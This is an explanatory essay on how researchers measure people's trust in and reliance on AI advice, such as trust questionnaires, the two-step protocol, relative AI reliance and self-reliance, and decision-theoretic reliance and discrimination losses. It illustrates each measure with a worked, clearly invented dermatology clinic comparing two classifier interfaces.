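An audit can show that the invented clinic's classifier is good, but not whether the clinic's doctors will know when to overrule it. That requires testing the doctors. Researchers have mostly tested people by asking how much they trust a model, counting how often they agree with it, counting how often they switch to its answer, or measuring how many of their final decisions are right. These methods can rank the same two products in opposite orders.

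### Asking people

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) measures trust in a technology with a questionnaire of nine statements about its competence, its benevolence, its risks and the legal or other safeguards around it. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the average is their trust score. To find out what a score means, the researchers showed 938 people a short video about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments. The respondents then filled in the questionnaire and described their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely".

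Beltrão and colleagues treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust and recommend a moderate to high level of trust. But whether a score is too high depends on how good the system is. A questionnaire doesn't measure that, and the respondents couldn't know it because they had only watched a video. A single score also hides differences between people. If trust and distrust are separate dimensions, as Visser and colleagues suggest, a doctor who likes the classifier and checks it closely could get the same score as one who is indifferent to it.

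People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system are only moderately related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with the tendency to follow the AI's advice, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* that the reason may be partly social. They interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted human teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. The students distrusted AI but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but a trust questionnaire would have predicted these students' behaviour badly.

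### Two decisions about each case

Counting agreement avoids the problem of self-reports but doesn't show whether the model influenced the person. If a doctor and a model both call a lesion harmless, the doctor may have followed the model or may have reached the same answer without it. The *two-step protocol* separates these possibilities by having a person decide alone, then see the model's advice and choose whether to revise the decision. Psychologists had long used this method to study how people use advice from each other.

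Suppose the clinic uses it to compare two interfaces for presenting the classifier's advice, A and B, on 100 hard lesions. The doctors label each lesion suspicious or harmless. For simplicity, assume that their first answers are the same with both interfaces, and that they never change an answer the classifier agrees with.

| Invented first answers | Lesions | Right in the end with A | Right in the end with B |
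|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor and model both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 82 |

The doctors alone are right about 70 lesions and the model alone about 80. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several common measures, including the share of final answers that match the model's, the share of initial disagreements in which people switch, and accuracy in those disagreements. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two more:

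relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where only the model was right at first,

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right at first.

| Measure in the invented study | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 86% |
| Switches when doctor and model disagreed | 67% | 53% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 82% |
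| Accuracy when doctor and model disagreed | 60% | 73% |
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 80% |

Interface B is better because doctors' final answers are more accurate with it, but a company that wanted doctors to accept its product would choose A, which produces more agreement and more switching. In 70 of A's 90 agreements, the doctors had already chosen the same answer before seeing any advice, and six of the 20 switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Final accuracy doesn't show what B improved, however. Doctors could also have reached B's 82% by switching to right advice 18 times out of 20 and refusing wrong advice only four times out of ten. The clinic would then need to protect them from bad advice, whereas with B it should work on getting them to accept good advice.

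Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for beating the model. The answers that people rescue from wrong advice have to outnumber the right answers that they reject:

relative self-reliance × cases where only the person was right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the model was right.

With interface A, the doctors get 0.4 × 10 = 4 answers right that the model got wrong, but get 0.3 × 20 = 6 wrong that the model got right, so they score two points below the model. With interface B, the first number rises to eight and the second stays at six, so they score two points above it.

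The clinic shouldn't choose B on this evidence alone, because relative self-reliance was measured on only ten lesions. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 17% to 69% for interface A and 49% to 94% for B. Small samples are a general problem with this measure, because it uses cases in which the model is wrong and the person is right to show whether people can resist bad advice, and a better model produces fewer of them.

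### Switching at random

Either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures can mislead if reported alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only the importance of each feature, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Relative AI reliance alone would have made the examples look like an improvement.

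Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%, even though they cannot tell right advice from wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) accounts for this by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Random switching would produce a ratio of 1. The invented interface A has a ratio of 70% to 60%, or about 1.2, and B has 70% to 20%, or 3.5.

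The comparison changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier. For half of the people, LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the classifier.

| Schemmer and colleagues' experiment | Advice only | Advice with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
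| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People who saw only the advice switched to it 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, which is almost what random switching would give. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases where people rejected wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but people were mostly keeping their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so people were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. The rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and people with highlighting didn't significantly outperform the better of person and classifier.

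The trust ratings did not reflect this change. Participants who reported higher trust tended to switch to correct advice more often and resist wrong advice less often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that tests the difference directly. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper concludes that the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

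### Three definitions in 22 studies

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used behaviour to measure appropriate reliance and found three competing definitions. Ten studies used the traditional definition, which compares only the advice with the final decision, so any wrong decision that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which excludes cases where the person and the model agreed from the start. The remaining two used a definition based on *dominance*, which considers all combinations of first answer, advice and final answer to determine whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful.

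The choice of definition changes the over-reliance rate for the invented interface A. By the traditional definition, doctors over-relied on 16 of the model's 20 mistakes, or 80%. But they had made ten of those 16 mistakes themselves before seeing any advice. Schemmer and colleagues' definition excludes these ten, so doctors over-relied in six of the remaining ten cases, or 60%. The advice didn't cause the ten shared mistakes, but they still matter to patients, and a second opinion that failed to correct them was of little use.

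Raees and Papangelis also list which interventions helped.

| Reported effect on appropriate reliance | Interventions or conditions |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, explanations in the form of logical deductions, second opinions, changes to the effort or benefit of checking |
| Negative | Harder tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example, explanations by feature importance, displays of the AI's uncertainty |

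This list is too simple to guide designers. Its positive entries rest partly on experiments by Lu, Wang and Yin on second opinions and by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on cognitive forcing. Both interventions reduced over-reliance without clearly improving accuracy, which is less than achieving appropriate reliance. The same focus on over-reliance appears across the field, where 13 of the 22 studies measured it as such and only eight measured under-reliance. The entry for explanations by example also conflicts with the results on explanation style, which went in opposite directions on the two measures, so averaging them could easily look like no effect.

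### Do people and models do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the main results as Hedges' *g*, which, like *d*, is a difference between averages divided by the typical spread. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The invented interface A fits this pattern, where the doctors scored 70% alone, the model scored 80% alone and the two together scored 78%.

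The results varied widely around the average, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better, the combination tended to beat both. On average, combinations showed losses in tasks where people had to make a decision and gains in tasks where they had to create something. When Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect.

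These experiments mostly tested classifiers and predate today's leading language models. To address this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use software to update a meta-analysis as new studies appear. The overall result so far is the same. Combinations of people and AI do significantly better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two is better on its own.

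People with good advice can do worse than the advice if they combine it poorly with their own judgment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and co-authors in which AI predictions did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although two readings of the same image are likely to share some mistakes.

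The better of the doctor alone and the classifier alone is a demanding standard, and it isn't always relevant. If the clinic could let the classifier decide alone, that would be better than using interface A. But if the law or the patients require a doctor's decision, the realistic alternative is the doctor alone, and interface A leads to eight more correct decisions in 100.

### Comparison with an ideal decision maker

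*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictions. With Interface A, for example, the doctors would have done better by accepting every answer, which suggests they relied on the model too little. But they accepted wrong advice 16 times and rejected right advice only six times, which suggests they relied on it too much.

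The definition also judges each decision by its result, which people don't know when they decide. If a model is right in 90% of cases that look a certain way, someone who follows it in all of them is acting sensibly, even in the 10% where it is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the model are right in each kind of case. For each case, the ideal decision maker chooses between the person's first answer and the model's.

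Suppose the only useful clue in the clinic's study is whether the photograph resembles the model's training data. The doctors and the model disagree about 30 lesions. In 18 of these, the photograph resembles the training data, and the model is right about 16. In the other 12 it doesn't, and the model is right about only four and the doctors about eight. The ideal decision maker follows the model when the photograph resembles the training data and the doctor when it doesn't, and so gets 16 + 8 = 24 of the disagreements right. With the 60 lesions that both got right, the total is 84.

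Guo and colleagues call the share of disagreements in which someone follows the model the *reliance level*. It is 18 out of 30, or 60%, for the ideal decision maker, 67% for doctors with interface A and 53% for doctors with interface B. To separate the sources of error, they calculate the best score possible at the doctors' reliance level, which requires following the model in the right cases. The *reliance loss* is the gap between the ideal decision maker's score and this best score, and it comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between this best score and the doctors' real score, and it comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

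| Invented results, in right answers out of 100 | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision maker | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Ideal choice of cases at the doctors' reliance level | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Doctors | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Reliance loss | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 5.3 | 0.4 |

Both groups of doctors are about seven points from the ideal reliance level, but the reliance loss is larger with B. Doctors with B ignore the model on two familiar photographs, where it is nearly always right, while the extra switches with A could be limited to unfamiliar ones, where the choice matters less. B is still far better overall, because doctors with A lose so much by following the model in the wrong cases. Telling doctors with A to trust the model less would recover at most 0.7 points. They need a clue that separates familiar from unfamiliar photographs, or a reason to notice the clue they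 already have.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the model, which is the ideal score minus the better of the person's and the model's scores. Here the largest possible gain is 84 − 80 = 4 points, and interface B achieves half of it.

They reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision maker barely beat the classifier, because people's own answers added almost nothing. No explanation could have made the team much better than the classifier alone, so the experiment was badly suited to finding one that helped. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that people followed the model too often on their law school admission questions. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and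 most of their loss came from poor discrimination. In the last experiment, people judged the risk that a defendant would be arrested again, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

It is hard to work out what the ideal decision maker could know. Every photograph is different, so a researcher who treats each one as its own kind of case gives the ideal decision maker perfect hindsight. In the invented study, that would raise the ideal decision maker's score from 84 to 90, and all 12 points of A's shortfall would count as poor discrimination. Grouping similar cases, as in the example above, gives a more cautious figure but may discard clues that a doctor could use. Guo and colleagues used the hindsight version for their main results and report that the grouped version supported the same conclusions.

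### Threats to validity

All these measures describe how people behaved in an experiment, and people may behave differently in a clinic. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices, and seven used simulated AI rather than a working model. Almost half gave people tasks unrelated to their expertise. When the model is wrong, someone who knows nothing about the task can be right only by luck, so such studies may underestimate how well experts can reject bad advice. But experts also have habits and professional pride that novices lack, so the studies could instead overestimate it.

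Some studies use a *proxy task*, which replaces the real decision with something easier to measure, such as guessing what the model will answer. Buçinca and co-authors reported in 2020 that neither results from proxy tasks nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted performance on real decision tasks. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who were best at guessing the model's predictions were no better at using them.

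The stakes in these experiments are usually low. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer, whereas missing a melanoma could kill a patient. They also chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, although it was normally right on about 86%. This gave them enough wrong advice to analyse, but seeing wrong advice so often may make people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

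The two-step protocol can itself change behaviour. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. They suggest collecting answers from people who get no advice, using these to predict what each participant would have said alone, and showing participants the advice immediately. Participants then have no earlier answer to defend, but some predictions will be wrong, which also distorts the measurement.

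Participants also see few predictions. Those in Schemmer and colleagues' study judged 16 reviews, and those in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study rated 15 photographs. Experiments this short can't show whether a doctor will still check a classifier's answers after it has been right a thousand times.

Ventura and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93). The researchers had hoped to learn whether people separate their own attitude from the model's quality, but the three questions seem to have measured nearly the same thing. A study that reports improvements in all three ratings may therefore have found only one improvement.

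Most of the measures work only for questions with one right answer. A discharge letter written by a language model may be accurate in most places, slightly misleading in one and badly organised throughout. A doctor who keeps half of it has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such cases.

### Objections to measuring trust

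Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, argue that researchers should stop using trust to judge explanations. By their account, developers first added explanations to persuade a sceptical public to accept their software, and researchers kept measuring trust after that purpose had passed. They warn that designers who optimise for trust may inflate it and hide what a system can really do. They think trust should grow from experience with a useful system, so researchers should measure it only in long studies of real use.

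They would measure *utility* instead, or how much an explanation helps someone do a particular job. A developer might need to work out why a model made a mistake, a buyer to choose the better of two models, and a rejected loan applicant to challenge the decision. Researchers would randomly give some people the explanation and others only the model's output, then compare their performance. They could also test people alone and the model alone, in case the model does best without anyone's help. In one such experiment, people tried to identify a tree from a photograph of a leaf. Those who saw only the model's answer did about as well as the model alone, and those who also saw an explanation did better than both.

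*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) makes a more radical objection that also applies to utility. It imagines a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker followed correct advice, so every measure above would record a success. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

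Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust makes sense only in what decision theorists call a *small world*, where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a *large world*, some of these are unknown. There may be no correct answer to judge the advice against, and talking with an AI may change what the person wants. They apply this to Guo and colleagues' ideal decision maker, who needs known goals and probabilities, so the idea applies only when someone has already defined the problem.

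Both kinds of problem arise in the clinic. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is a melanoma. But whether a frail 90-year-old should have the biopsy depends on what the patient values, and a doctor who follows an accurate classifier may never ask about that. Measuring relative AI reliance would not reveal this failure. Benk and Sokol would judge such decisions by whether the doctor considered the right goals and chose a sensible way to decide. They admit that this is hard, because few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, even if the reasoning was sound.

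Despite both objections, the clinic still needs some measure. It has to decide whether to buy the classifier and which interface to use, and if nobody measures how doctors behave with each interface, the decision will probably depend on which looks more convincing. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and recognising a melanoma is close to that. Trust ratings have a smaller role. They can help explain a result about behaviour but can't replace it. Doctors may also stop using an interface they rate as untrustworthy, even if they make better decisions with it, and the clinic would want to know that before paying for it.

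### A minimal test of a new modality

Suppose a company offers the clinic a new panel that shows the five training photographs most similar to the patient's lesion. A fair test would use doctors who might work with the panel. They would judge old photographs with known diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk. The researchers would randomly assign the doctors to three groups.

| Group in the invented trial | What doctors see after their first answer |
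|---|---|
| Standard | The model's answer and its confidence |
| New panel | The same, with the five most similar training photographs |
| Sham panel | The same, with five randomly chosen training photographs that have the label the model gave |

Every doctor answers alone first, so the trial also measures how well doctors do without help. The model's own score is already known. The sham panel tests whether the real one works because of its content. If both panels raise agreement equally, doctors are trusting the model more for reasons unrelated to what the similar photographs show.

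The researchers should publish their choice of main outcome before the study starts. For the clinic, this could be the total harm from wrong decisions, with a missed melanoma counting as much as 20 unnecessary biopsies. They should also report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and test whether the panel's effect on how often people switch to the advice depends on whether the advice is right. A trust questionnaire can come at the end, where it can't influence the decisions.

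The size of the trial depends on how often the model is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in relative self-reliance from 60% to 75%, each group needs about 150 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. If one in ten decisions about hard lesions meets that condition, each group needs about 1,500 decisions, such as 50 doctors judging 30 lesions each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same doctor or about the same lesion tend to be alike. A single clinic can't run a trial this large, but a developer or a group of hospitals could.

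Including more lesions that the model gets wrong would make the trial smaller, but might make the doctors unusually suspicious. As a compromise, the researchers could keep the usual error rate for most doctors and raise it for a few, to see whether their behaviour changes. Another small group should see the advice without answering first, as they would in ordinary work. The researchers should retest the same doctors after they have used the panel for several months, with new photographs, including some that the model is known to get wrong.
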